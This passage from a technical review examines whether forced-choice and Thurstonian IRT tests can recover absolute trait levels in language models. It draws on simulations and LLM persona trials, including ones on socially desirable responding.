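Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this last point in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They tested the Llama models that Maiya and colleagues trained, but had them choose between tasks instead of traits. Across 1,000 tasks, the utilities of the misaligned version correlated at −0.14 with those of the original. Since $a_m$ is always positive, a change of unit can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one. Training must have changed the order of the model's preferences, at least for tasks.

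The main experiment by Gilg and colleagues shows how to compare profiles without assuming a common scale. They prompted Gemma 3 27B to play six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character, and compared these with the default assistant. The model chose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which ranged from ordinary chat requests to competition mathematics and harmful requests.

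Gilg and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstonian utility model for each persona. They explain that each set of utilities is "identifiable only up to an affine transform", which means that its zero point and scale are arbitrary. So to compare preferences for different topics, they standardised the utilities within each persona by subtracting the persona's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlations between personas ranged from 0.51, for the mathematician and a power-seeking strategist, to −0.27, for the slacker and the evil character.

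Noise alone doesn't explain these low correlations. When Gilg and colleagues added the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and measured the default assistant again on 200 tasks, the two sets of utilities correlated at 0.975. The default assistant's utilities also didn't depend much on the choice of tasks. Refitting them after removing any one of the five task sources gave correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 with the original fit. However, Gilg and colleagues deliberately chose personas with different preferences, so their figures don't show how similar two personas usually are.

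Standardising does not recover levels. The slacker may dislike nearly all of the 6,000 tasks, but its average becomes zero, like every other persona's. Dividing by the spread can also make one strong preference cause others to look weaker. Suppose a persona's utilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit. If the persona came to dislike a random tenth of the tasks by 5 logits more, the standard deviation would rise to about 1.8. A 1-logit difference between two mathematics tasks would shrink from 1 standard deviation to about 0.55, even though the persona's preference between them had not changed.

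### Order claims and level claims

Developers often write a specification of the character they want a model to have. The trait test can check only some of the statements in it. These statements include order claims, about which of two traits ranks higher in a model, and level claims, about how strong a trait is.

| Claim about a model | Type | Can the trait test check it? |
|---|---|---|
| More candid than agreeable | Order | Yes |
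| Puts candour ahead of agreeableness, unlike the last version | Order, in two models | Yes |
| Very candid | Level | No |
| Never sycophantic | Level | No |
| More candid than the last version | Level, in two models | No |

To check the first claim, an auditor could treat "direct" as the word for candour and compare its score with the score for "agreeable". The difference has a standard error of about 27 Elo points, so a lead of 100 points would be convincing. The auditor could also offer the model only these two words in 1,000 trials, which would measure the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. To check the second claim, the auditor would have to run the same test on both versions. But if "direct" leads in both, the auditor can't tell which version puts more weight on candour without knowing the units of each version's scores.

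The constitutions that Maiya and colleagues wrote for their personas consist mostly of level claims. The remorseful persona says "I constantly apologize", and the poetic one says it "occasionally" speaks in rhythm or soft rhyme. The trait test can show that the model favours "remorseful" over most other words, but not how often it apologises. The "flourishing" constitution does contain an order claim, that the model puts the good of humanity above its own interests, but the test can't check it because the list of traits has no word for self-interest to compare with "ethical".

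Order claims can also be ambiguous. "More candid than agreeable" may mean that the model chooses candour when the two conflict, or that it ranks higher among models for candour than for agreeableness. A model could prefer "agreeable" to "direct" and still be one of the most direct models available, if other models prefer "agreeable" even more strongly. The trait test can check only the claim about the model's own preferences, so a specification should state which meaning applies.

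### When the same profile hides different behaviour

Two models with the same profile may behave very differently. *Emotional–Social Intelligence Profiles and Adaptive Professional Functioning Among Teachers* found a similar case among teachers, whom it sorted into four groups that differed mainly in overall level, from low on every ability to high on every ability. The highest group scored 1.06 standard deviations above the average teacher in stress management and 1.3 to 1.5 above in the other abilities. Relative scores would make stress management look like this group's weakness, although the group was better at it than most teachers.

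Borg and Bardi raise a similar objection to centring people's ratings of values. They argue that a person's average rating, which centring removes, partly measures how much values guide that person and could help predict well-being. Centring also shifts correlations, as a fixed total does. In a review they cite of 60 studies, the correlation between agreeableness and valuing power was −0.57 with centred ratings and −0.25 with raw ones.

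Developers of language models may mainly need to know how strong a trait is, which a forced-choice profile leaves out. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) trained models to be playful or poetic at different strengths and had a judge rate how strongly each one showed the trait, from 0 to 4, compared with the untrained model. One rating meant a shift that could still come from a slightly colourful assistant, and another meant an unmistakable change of style. "Playful" could rank first in a forced-choice profile at either rating. Such ratings measure level directly, but one weakness is that an overtrained model could still be rated highly playful after its replies had stopped making sense.

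The objection matters less for traits that compete, such as candour and agreeableness in a reply about a bad poem, because their relative strength largely determines what the model does. It matters more when a developer wants to limit a behaviour, because two models may both rank "sycophantic" last while one flatters users in 1% of its replies and the other in 20%.

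## Whether recovered levels come from the choices or from the assumptions

A Thurstonian IRT model estimates a level for every trait by combining the respondent's choices with an assumption about the population the respondent comes from. The estimated levels differ between respondents, as they did in the customer service questionnaire, and supporters of the model treat these differences as information that older scoring discarded. When the choices contain little information about a level, the estimate depends mostly on the assumption, but the output looks the same as when it depends mostly on the choices.

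### How an assumption produces a level

The model assumes that trait levels in the population are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and certain correlations between traits. Suppose a test measures "warm", "gentle" and "formal" with equal loadings, and a respondent's choices put "warm" and "gentle" at the same level, three units above "formal". The true levels could be (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, −3) or any other combination with the same gaps, so the software picks the one that is most probable in the assumed population.

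If "warm" and "gentle" both stand at $x$, "formal" stands at $x-3$. When $r$ is the assumed correlation between "warm" and "gentle", and "formal" is unrelated to both, the most probable combination is the one that minimises

$$\frac{2x^2}{1+r}+(x-3)^2$$

| Assumed correlation | Warm | Gentle | Formal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 1.42 | −1.58 | 0.42 |

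The choices are identical in both rows. The above-average profile in the second row comes entirely from the assumed correlation, because two traits that usually go together are less surprising when both are high. If the population really has that correlation, the estimated averages are a weak guide to the true ones and would correlate with them at only about 0.27 across the population. If every pair of traits had the same correlation, everyone's estimated average would be zero.

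Xiao and colleagues note that when the loadings in a block are equal or too close to distinguish, the analyst may have to add an assumption, fixing a correlation between traits at its expected value, before the model can be estimated. Researchers usually don't know that value.

The choices can also contribute something themselves, through unequal loadings. Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, worked out how much. If a pair has standardised loadings $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, its information about the average of the two traits and about their difference is

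$$I_{\text{average}}=\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}{2-\lambda_1^2-\lambda_2^2},\qquad I_{\text{difference}}=\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)^2}{4(2-\lambda_1^2-\lambda_2^2)}$$

Information here is the inverse of an estimate's squared standard error, and it adds up over pairs. The formulas give upper bounds on information because they assume that respondents report exactly how strongly they prefer one statement to the other.

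| Loadings | Information about the average | Information about the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 and −0.7 | 2.59 | 0.003 |

Even if the difference between the traits were already known, estimating their average with a standard error of 0.3 would take about 970 pairs of the second kind but only five of the third.

### Simulations with three to five traits

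In a simulation, researchers invent respondents with known trait levels, generate their choices from the model, and check how well the scoring recovers the levels. In *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models* (2019), Bürkner, Schulte and Holling simulated 180 conditions with 2,000 respondents each. The tests measured three to five traits in blocks of three statements, and each trait appeared in 9 to 27 blocks. The loadings were all positive in some conditions and half negative in others.

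When all loadings were positive, the scores still behaved much as if their total were fixed. In tests with nine blocks per trait and high loadings, scores for three uncorrelated traits correlated at about −0.44, and scores for five at about −0.22. Fully ipsative scores, which do have a fixed total, would correlate at −0.5 and −0.25. Bürkner and colleagues call such scores partially ipsative because the total varies between respondents, but a person's score on one trait still depends on their other traits.

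The conditions in which all traits correlated at 0.3 are especially useful because, with equal correlations, any information about a respondent's average level must come from the choices rather than from the assumed population. The table below compares the simulated reliability (the squared correlation between estimated and true levels) with the highest value that contrasts alone could reach, which is the square of Clemans's correlation between levels and ipsative scores. All the loadings were between 0.65 and 0.95 in absolute value.

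| Traits | Blocks per trait | Ceiling for contrasts alone | Equally keyed | Mixed keyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 27 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

With nine blocks per trait, the equally keyed tests did about as well as perfectly measured contrasts would with no information about levels. The longer tests did clearly better, so Brown and Maydeu-Olivares are right that unequal loadings can reveal levels. But this took 135 statements for five traits, and the result was still below the 0.90 that a mixed keyed test achieved with 45.

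The last row comes from separate simulations with 30 traits and 1,000 respondents. When Bürkner and colleagues made the 30 traits uncorrelated, or gave them the correlations found in a commercial questionnaire, equally keyed tests reached reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.91, almost as high as mixed keyed ones. They considered it unrealistic for 30 traits to all correlate positively, and concluded that the model can work with equally keyed statements if the test measures many traits. However, they ran each of these conditions only once, and with high loadings.

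When three different programs fitted the model with three uncorrelated traits and equally keyed blocks, their estimates correlated with one another at 0.96 to 0.99, but with the true levels at only 0.78 to 0.85. An auditor who got the same trait levels from two programs would therefore learn little about whether the levels were right.

### More traits and realistic loadings

*Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020) filled the gap between five and 30 traits. Its 384 conditions combined six numbers of traits (5 to 30), four sample sizes (100 to 1,000), equal or mixed keying, high or realistic loadings, uncorrelated or realistically correlated traits, and Thurstonian or traditional scoring. Respondents ranked the statements in blocks of three, with nine blocks per trait. The realistic loadings averaged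 0.5, and the realistic correlations came from the German NEO-PI-R, a personality questionnaire with 30 scales.

The encouraging result for 30 traits depended on the high loadings. With realistic loadings, realistic correlations and equal keying, the typical error (root mean square error) of a Thurstonian score was never below 0.46 standard deviations, even with 30 traits and 1,000 respondents. For someone estimated to be exactly average, an error of 0.46 gives a 95% interval from −0.90 to 0.90, which covers 63% of the population. The error for traditional scoring was 0.67. Thurstonian scoring was usually more reliable than traditional scoring, but the gain in reliability never exceeded 0.1.

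Schulte and colleagues also directly tested the recovery of levels by correlating each respondent's true average over all traits with the estimated average. With equally keyed blocks, this correlation never exceeded 0.85, and it reached that value only with 30 traits, high loadings and realistic correlations between traits. Even then, more than a quarter of the variation in people's averages was unexplained. Traditional scoring recovers none of this variation because it gives everyone the same average.

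When the traits were uncorrelated, true and estimated averages correlated weakly, and adding traits didn't strengthen the correlation, even though the loadings varied as much as before. Schulte and colleagues conclude that information about levels came mainly from the correlations between traits, and far less from differences in loadings. They also matched statements so that loadings within a block differed as much as possible, but saw no improvement in the conditions they tried.

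Bürkner's later analysis helps explain why measuring more traits improves the estimates when the traits are correlated. In the NEO-PI-R, on average 23% of the variance in each Big Five trait can be predicted from the other four. For each of the 30 narrower scales, 81% can be predicted from the other 29. The model can therefore estimate a narrow trait largely from the respondent's other traits. That is sensible for a new respondent from the same population, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on the population's correlations being right.

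Mixed keying largely solved the problem in these simulations, with both five and 30 traits, even under traditional scoring. When someone high on both traits in a mixed-keyed pair chooses the positive statement, they earn points on both, so the total is no longer fixed. Most of the improvement therefore came from the pairs, and Thurstonian scoring added a smaller, consistent gain in precision.

### Supplying the true item properties

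Errors in estimating the loadings and trait correlations from the same choices may have spoiled the scores in these simulations. Frick, Brown and Wetzel avoided such errors in *Investigating the Normativity of Trait Estimates From Multidimensional Forced-Choice Data* by giving the scoring program the true values. They simulated 5 or 15 traits with loadings between 0.65 and 0.95, and repeated every condition 1,000 times with 1,000 respondents.

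The equally keyed tests still recovered levels less accurately than the mixed keyed ones. The average error for the sum of two traits was 0.64, compared with 0.40 when half or two thirds of the comparisons were mixed keyed. For the difference between two traits, the error was about 0.4 whatever the keying. Frick and colleagues illustrate the cause with two simulated people who had the same profile shape but different overall levels. In an equally keyed test of five traits, the two people's probabilities of choosing the first statement differed by less than 0.10 on all 60 pairs.

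According to the supplement to *Investigating the Normativity of Trait Estimates*, errors in the total score were about three times as large with equal keying as when half the comparisons were mixed, for both 5 and 15 traits. In another simulation with five traits, having a third of the comparisons mixed worked as well as having half mixed.

Frick and colleagues also gave 999 people a Big Five questionnaire in two formats, usually about two weeks apart. The forced-choice version had 20 blocks of three statements, matched for how desirable they sounded. The true–false version presented the same statements one at a time. Correlations between scores from the two formats ranged from 0.70 for conscientiousness to 0.93 for neuroticism. The two formats predicted facts such as body mass index about equally well, but the forced-choice scores were often less closely related to scores on other questionnaires.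 For example, agreeableness correlated with quality of life at 0.11 in the forced-choice version and 0.42 in the true–false version. The other questionnaires used rating scales, so a habit of giving favourable answers could have inflated the true–false correlations.

Frick and colleagues saw no notable ipsativity in these data, partly because the average correlation between the five forced-choice traits was 0.07, not clearly negative. This check is weaker than it looks because the average depends on which way neuroticism is scored. Nearly all the mixed-keyed comparisons involved neuroticism, and if we score that trait as emotional stability, only 8 of the 60 comparisons are mixed. Fully ipsative scores for five traits have an average correlation of −0.25 when all the traits point in the desirable direction. Reversing one trait changes the sign of four of the ten correlations, which brings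 the average to about −0.05 and hides most of the negative correlation that ipsativity produces.

The correlation between emotional stability and conscientiousness is more worrying. It was 0.35 in the true–false version and −0.28 in the forced-choice version. Partial ipsativity would push the correlation down, although favourable answering in the true–false version could also explain part of the gap.

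The simulations by Schulte and colleagues and by Frick and colleagues agree about equal keying, and Frick and colleagues advise against measuring a few traits with only positively keyed statements, regardless of the scoring method. They recommend including some mixed-keyed blocks, which in their simulation made Thurstonian scores as comparable between people as true–false scores. Schulte and colleagues object that mixed keying makes flattering answers possible again.

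### Level information against resistance to flattering answers

Job applicants can usually spot the flattering statement in a mixed-keyed pair and choose it regardless of their personality, as in the example from Jansen and Schulze. Bürkner and colleagues point out that simulations miss this because the simulated respondents answer honestly. The reliabilities of 0.9 and above for mixed-keyed tests are therefore a best case.

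Pairing equally desirable statements removes the temptation to choose the more flattering one, but both statements are then usually keyed in the same direction, so the pairs measure differences between traits well and the level of each trait badly. Renaming a trait after its opposite doesn't help. If a tester replaces emotional stability with neuroticism, the trait's flattering statements now have negative loadings, and pairing them with flattering statements about other traits produces mixed-keyed pairs that are easy to match for desirability. But the statements and choices are the same as before, so they contain the same information.

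Researchers disagree about how serious the temptation to fake is. Frick and colleagues cite studies in which people told to fake raised their scores less on forced-choice tests than on rating scales, even when the blocks had mixed keying. But a smaller rise in the average doesn't guarantee accurate individual scores. Bürkner describes a study of graded comparisons in which forced choice limited the rise, but honest and faked scores agreed less well than they did on rating scales.

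Bürkner sees two possible solutions. The tester could use mixed keyed pairs whose statements sound equally desirable, which are difficult to find, though there is some early evidence that it can be done. Alternatively, the tester could use equally keyed pairs with very different loadings. Bürkner calculates that 90 such pairs, answered on a five-point scale, can measure ten traits with reliability above 0.8 if some of the traits correlate negatively, the loadings average 0.8 and the loadings within each pair differ by 0.2. These calculations assume that the tester already knows the loadings and correlations, and Bürkner says that the design still needs testing on people.

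An extreme version of the second approach would pair each trait statement with an equally attractive statement that measures none of the traits. The added statement would in effect be a reference option and have the same weakness, because respondents will differ in how much they like it for reasons the model doesn't include.

For language models, neutral opposites such as "formal" and "casual" largely avoid the trade-off, and one such pair can be enough to correct the levels of all the traits on the list. But any error in the measured level of formality would then shift the levels of all the other traits.

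### Why more trials do not supply the origin

A person who answers a pair once reveals only which statement they preferred. For pairs matched on desirability, Bürkner estimates that such an answer carries on average about 13% of the information that the exact strength of the preference would, and that a five-point answer carries about 65%. A language model can answer the same pair thousands of times, and how often it picks each statement shows the strength of its preference almost exactly. Repetition can therefore recover most of the information a single choice loses, though it may not remove the limits described above.

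Bürkner's formulas assume that the strength of each preference is known exactly. Even then, equal loadings give no information about a respondent's average across traits, and partial ipsativity persisted in his calculations. For equally keyed tests with few traits and similar loadings, the errors were largest for respondents who were high on all traits or low on all traits, because the assumed population pulled their estimates towards zero.

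Repeating the same statements is no substitute for adding new ones, even when the loadings are unequal. With loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, raising both traits by one unit changes the difference between the two utilities by only 0.1, while other influences on that difference have a standard deviation of about 0.93. Repetition averages out any momentary influences, but if a language model has a lasting preference for a particular word, that preference will affect every trial. The 970 pairs in the earlier calculation would then all have to be different.

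Mistakes in the loadings don't average out either. If the true difference between two loadings is 0.1 and the auditor believes it is 0.05, any estimated change in level that depends on that difference will be twice the true change, and more trials would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

A faster program doesn't recover the missing level. Heister, Doebler and Frick (2025), in *Bayesian Thurstonian IRT Modeling*, removed redundant comparisons from the calculation, such as A against C when the ranking already puts A above B and B above C. In their simulations this made estimation at least ten times faster and hardly changed the estimates. All the simulated tests had two thirds of their items unequally keyed, so the study doesn't address the missing level. Tests made of pairs, like the one by Maiya and colleagues, have no redundant comparisons to remove.

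An auditor also has difficulty knowing which population to assume. A publisher of human tests can estimate trait correlations from a large sample and reasonably expect the next applicant to resemble the people in it. But a newly trained checkpoint may not resemble earlier models, because training can change which traits go together. In the example with "warm", "gentle" and "formal", one auditor might take the correlation of 0.8 from a collection of older models, and another might assume no correlation. They would report average levels of 0.42 and 0 for the same checkpoint, and more trials of the same kind could not show which auditor was right.

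## What trials on language models have shown

Most of the evidence on Thurstonian scoring comes from people and simulated respondents. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) appears to be the only published trial that uses the method to estimate language models' traits. (Gilg and colleagues also fitted a Thurstonian model, but only to estimate how much each persona liked each task.) Okada and colleagues tested whether models give flattering answers to personality questionnaires and whether forced choice prevents this. Their trial is fairly good evidence on those questions, but much weaker evidence on whether one model has more of a trait than another.

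### Nine models and fifty personas

The trial covered three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Every model played the same 50 invented people. To create each persona, Okada and colleagues drew a target score for each of the Big Five traits, using correlations between traits found in human data. They turned the scores into sentences of trait adjectives, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to show strength. The model's instructions were to answer all questions as that person would.

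GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of the available statements on a scale from 1 to 9. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs in which the two statements measured different traits and were almost equally desirable, differing by at most 0.18 points. For example, "Treat all people equally" was paired with "Complete tasks successfully", and "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties". To check the two models' ratings, Okada and colleagues also had them rate 100 trait adjectives, and the results correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings.

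Each model, in each persona, answered the 60 statements in two formats. In one, it rated each statement from 1 to 7. In the other, it compared the two statements in each pair on a scale from 1 (the left one is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate). It completed both formats twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to make a really good impression. With 9 models, 50 personas and 2 instructions, there were 900 questionnaires in each format.

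Okada and colleagues fitted a single Thurstonian model to all the forced-choice questionnaires and a comparable model to the ratings. Each completed questionnaire counts as one respondent, so GPT-5 playing a persona honestly and GPT-5 playing the same persona to impress are two respondents. The loadings and thresholds are the same for all respondents. As usual, the analysis fixes the origin and unit by giving each trait a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that tests of models' abilities also need this step.

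Pooling data across models gives the analyst a population of respondents, which an auditor with one checkpoint lacks. This population consists of personas played by nine models, and half of those personas are trying to make a good impression. A score of zero on the agreeableness scale is roughly the average across all of them.

### What the instruction to impress changed

For each persona, Okada and colleagues subtracted the honest score from the fake-good score. They divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences and reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive number always means a more flattering profile.

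With ratings, scores for all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted in the flattering direction, by about as much as people's scores do when researchers tell them to fake. With forced choice, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero. Okada and colleagues treat a shift of up to 0.2 as negligible and one above 0.5 as a reason to avoid the test. Averaged over traits, most models' shifts were above 0.5 with ratings and below 0.5 with forced choice, though some models still shifted noticeably.

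Despite this improvement, forced choice often recovered the personas' traits less well than ratings did. Okada and colleagues measured recovery as the correlation across personas between a trait's target and its estimated score under honest instructions, and with forced choice it stayed above 0.50 for most models. They acknowledge that part of the difference may come from the length of the test, since the ratings gave 60 answers per questionnaire and the pairs only 30.

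A noisier test also makes a shift look smaller on the study's measure, which divides the average shift by its standard deviation. Suppose the instruction raises a trait by 1 unit on average, and the rise varies between personas with a standard deviation of 0.5. A perfectly precise test would give an effect of 2. If measurement error added variation with a standard deviation of 1, the total standard deviation would be about 1.12 and the effect would drop to 0.89, even though the average rise was the same. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason the shifts were smaller with forced choice, because the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also moved much less.

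### Resisting flattery and missing real change

Okada and colleagues required 40 to 60% of the pairs to be mixed keyed, and 12 of the 30 pairs in the final test are. All 12 involve neuroticism, and no other pair does. If we score neuroticism as emotional stability, every pair becomes equally keyed, which is the usual result of matching statements on desirability.

The instruction to impress raises all the desirable traits together, and a shared rise barely changes the scores from equally keyed pairs. The test therefore resists self-flattery, which is an advantage for an employer or a safety auditor worried about faking.

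A forced-choice test that fails to detect a feigned improvement across all traits will also fail to detect a real one. If training actually made a model more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing, stable and open, the test would show little or no change, even though developers want this kind of change from character training.

Okada and colleagues let the loadings differ and estimated them from the data, which reduces this problem. But their scoring model assumes that the five traits are uncorrelated in the population, although the personas' targets were correlated. This assumption has the opposite effect, because it pulls the scores of a respondent who is high on every trait towards zero.

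### What the recovery figures leave open

The main results are changes within one model, so a constant error in that model's scores would cancel out. The recovery figures can't reveal such an error, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. For example, if two models play three personas whose agreeableness targets are −1, 0 and 1, and one model scores exactly 1 point higher than the other on every persona, both models' scores will have the same correlation with the targets.

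| Target | Score when model A plays the persona | Score when model B plays the persona |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Both models have a perfect recovery of 1, yet B scores half a unit higher every time.

High recovery doesn't show that a test measures trait levels, even within one model. Okada and colleagues created their personas using trait correlations that average 0.31 when neuroticism is reversed. With those correlations, a test that perfectly measured every difference between a persona's traits, but contained no information about the persona's overall level, would still produce scores that correlate with the targets at 0.74 on each of the five traits. Okada and colleagues call recovery strong from 0.70 upwards, so a test could meet their threshold without recovering any overall levels.

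Schulte and colleagues ran a better check on simulated people. Applied here, it would correlate each persona's average target (neuroticism reversed) with its average estimated score. The personas' average targets vary enough for this, with a standard deviation of about 0.67.

### Using the shared personas to compare models

Because all nine models played the same 50 people, the personas could also serve as anchors between models. For each trait, an analyst would fit a line to the honest scores:

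$$\hat\theta_{mp}=\alpha_m+\beta_m z_p+e_{mp}$$

Here $z_p$ is the target of persona $p$, $\alpha_m$ is model $m$'s score for a persona with a target of zero, and $\beta_m$ is how strongly its scores follow the targets. If every model plays the personas equally well and the statements work the same way in each, all nine should have the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the table, model A has an $\alpha$ of 0 and model B has an $\alpha$ of 0.5.

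Fifty personas are enough to detect a gap of that size. If scores scatter around each line with a standard deviation of 0.6 and the errors of the two models are independent, the difference between two values of $\alpha$ has a standard error of about 0.12. The analysis needs only the existing 450 honest forced-choice questionnaires and 50 target profiles. Okada and colleagues link to their data and code.

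A gap between two models could have several causes. The statements might work differently in model B, or B might play every persona more agreeably than described. The second cause is plausible because Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, found that prompts could not bring out some traits in the models they tested, such as high psychopathy or low conscientiousness. A model that resists unpleasant roles would have a higher $\alpha$, a lower $\beta$, or both. Judges could help separate the causes by comparing the two models' free replies in the same role.

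Equal values of $\alpha$ would not be enough to justify comparing models. If one model played every persona as better on all five traits, the equally keyed pairs would hide most of the difference. The analyst should therefore check that the test recovers the personas' average levels before comparing models.

The pooled model assumes that each statement has the same loading and threshold in all nine language models. This is doubtful, since *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that the statements that violate this kind of assumption vary from model to model.

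### What a persona's answers measure

Every questionnaire in the trial began with a persona, so the scores describe how each model plays a part rather than how GPT-5 or Claude behaves by default. The persona's adjectives and the test's statements also refer to the same traits, so recovery partly measures whether a model can match adjectives to statements.

Personas can also distort the relations between traits. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave questionnaires to 37 models playing survey respondents. On average, 67% of the pairs of subscales meant to measure different things were too closely related to count as distinct. One reason was that models reduced a detailed persona to a single direction, such as "hardworking", and gave similar ratings to every item that seemed to fit it. Correlations estimated from such respondents would be a poor guide to models answering as themselves.

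An auditor could add the default assistant to a trial like this one by leaving out the persona, and use the 50 personas as a fixed reference. Suppose the default's agreeableness score rises from 0.9 before training to 1.4 after it, while the personas' average rises from 0 to 0.3. Relative to the personas, the default gained 0.2, not 0.5. This correction is right if the scale moved by 0.3, but it removes a real change if training made the model more agreeable in every role.

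### Ratings and rankings of the default assistant

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, asked six default assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, how similar 120 statements were to their nature as an AI. In the rating version, the models scored each statement from 1 to 7. In the forced-choice version, they ranked the statements in blocks of three, with each statement in a block measuring a different trait. Li and colleagues built five versions of the forced-choice test so that each statement would be ranked against different ones.

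The scoring didn't use a response model. A positively keyed statement scored 1 if the model ranked it first, 0 if second and −1 if third, and a negatively keyed statement scored the reverse. Blocks that mix the two kinds let the total across traits vary, so the scores need not be fully ipsative, but each trait's score still depends on the statements its own were ranked against.

Li and colleagues conclude that forced choice captures differences between models better than ratings do. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), models' self-ratings for agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect were generally higher than people's and more tightly bunched. Small differences are easy to miss when every model rates itself near the top, but ranking separates the traits.

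That separation isn't necessarily a difference in level. Suppose two models would give the following ratings, and each ranks three positively keyed statements accordingly.

| | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Points for extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 6 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Model Y | 3 | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The models are equally extraverted, but they get the lowest and highest possible extraversion scores. Li and colleagues found that models had low to moderate extraversion in their ratings and much lower in their rankings. They suggest that the lower scores describe the models more accurately. Another explanation is that the models often had to rank statements about parties and friends against statements about careful work and helping others, which an assistant would put first.

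Ranking also ignores the size of a preference. If a model favors a conscientious statement only slightly over an agreeable one but answers consistently, it ranks the conscientious statement higher every time. This could be why the two traits had nearly identical scores in the ratings but clearly different positions in the rankings.

GPT-3.5 was an exception to the general pattern. Its ratings differed markedly from other models' ratings, but its forced-choice scores were similar. Ranking removes anything that raises or lowers all of a model's ratings together, whether an unusual use of the scale or an unusual character, so it is impossible to tell from the rankings which one made GPT-3.5's ratings different.

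### Consistency and temperature

Li and colleagues also report a consistency index for each format, but the two indices measure different things, so their values are not directly comparable. GPT-4o scored 0.92 with forced-choice rankings and 0.73 with ratings, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.82 and 0.33.

For rankings, the models saw each block in all six orders, and the index is the average share of presentations in which a model ranked a pair of statements in the order it gave more often. That share can't fall below one half, and a model that ranked at random would score about 0.66. The lowest result in the trial, 0.78 for GLM-4-9B, is therefore only about 0.12 above chance.

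For ratings, the index compares a model's average on positively keyed statements with its average on negatively keyed ones, whose ratings are first reversed. A model that answered 4 to everything would have a perfect score of 1. Llama scored 0.33, so its two averages were about 4.7 points apart. A model would get that score by giving about 6.3 both to statements such as "I am organised" and to their opposites.

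This affects the proposal to anchor choices by asking a model about one trait at a time. If a general tendency to agree or disagree caused the whole gap, it would have pushed Llama's ratings about 2.3 points in one direction, compared with about 0.5 for GLM-4-9B. An auditor who assumed a common threshold would mistake the difference between these shifts for a difference in character. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning hardly affected some models' scores but shifted those of others. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) is the most critical of such questionnaires, attributing the profiles largely to the way they are measured. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) accepts that models' answers are stable enough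 to score and differ systematically between models, but argues that this does not show the scores mean what they would mean for a person.

Li and colleagues also tested how temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affects forced-choice scores. They raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed, while Llama and GLM became less consistent above 0.7. They conclude that temperature affects forced-choice scores less than ratings, but the trial can't show this because they varied temperature only in the forced-choice test. The results also matter for the unit problem, because the same temperature doesn't make all models equally consistent.

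### Choices within a single trait

A forced choice can also be between high and low levels of the same trait. Lee and colleagues built TRAIT, a test with 8,000 questions on the Big Five and three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each question describes a situation and offers four courses of action, two that suit someone high on the trait and two that suit someone low on it. In one example, a user who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks sociable instead of peaceful. The model can advise them to walk alone or to keep inviting friends.

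In the test Lee and colleagues used, a model's score on each trait depends only on the questions about that trait, so a model could choose the high option on every trait. The test can therefore support claims about the level of a trait, such as their finding that GPT-4 was significantly more agreeable than GPT-3.5. They also found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant raised agreeableness and conscientiousness and lowered extraversion and openness. The two falls can't be by-products of the two rises, as they could be in a test with a fixed total.

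Like a choice between opposite words, the comparison assumes that only the trait makes the high options more appealing to one model than to another. Lee and colleagues did not pair the options for equal desirability, so a model that has learned which answers sound good may choose them for that reason. A different selection of situations could also give the same model a different level. Each description of a trait appeared in five situations, and for agreeableness the models split their answers two to three on about half of the descriptions.

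In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between two legitimate options at opposite ends of a cultural value, such as traditional versus secular. When they changed the role, topic, language or temperature, scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept broadly the same order. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern with eight models. Translating 18 dilemmas into English moved the models' profiles by about 0.20 on average but left the relations between the profiles intact.

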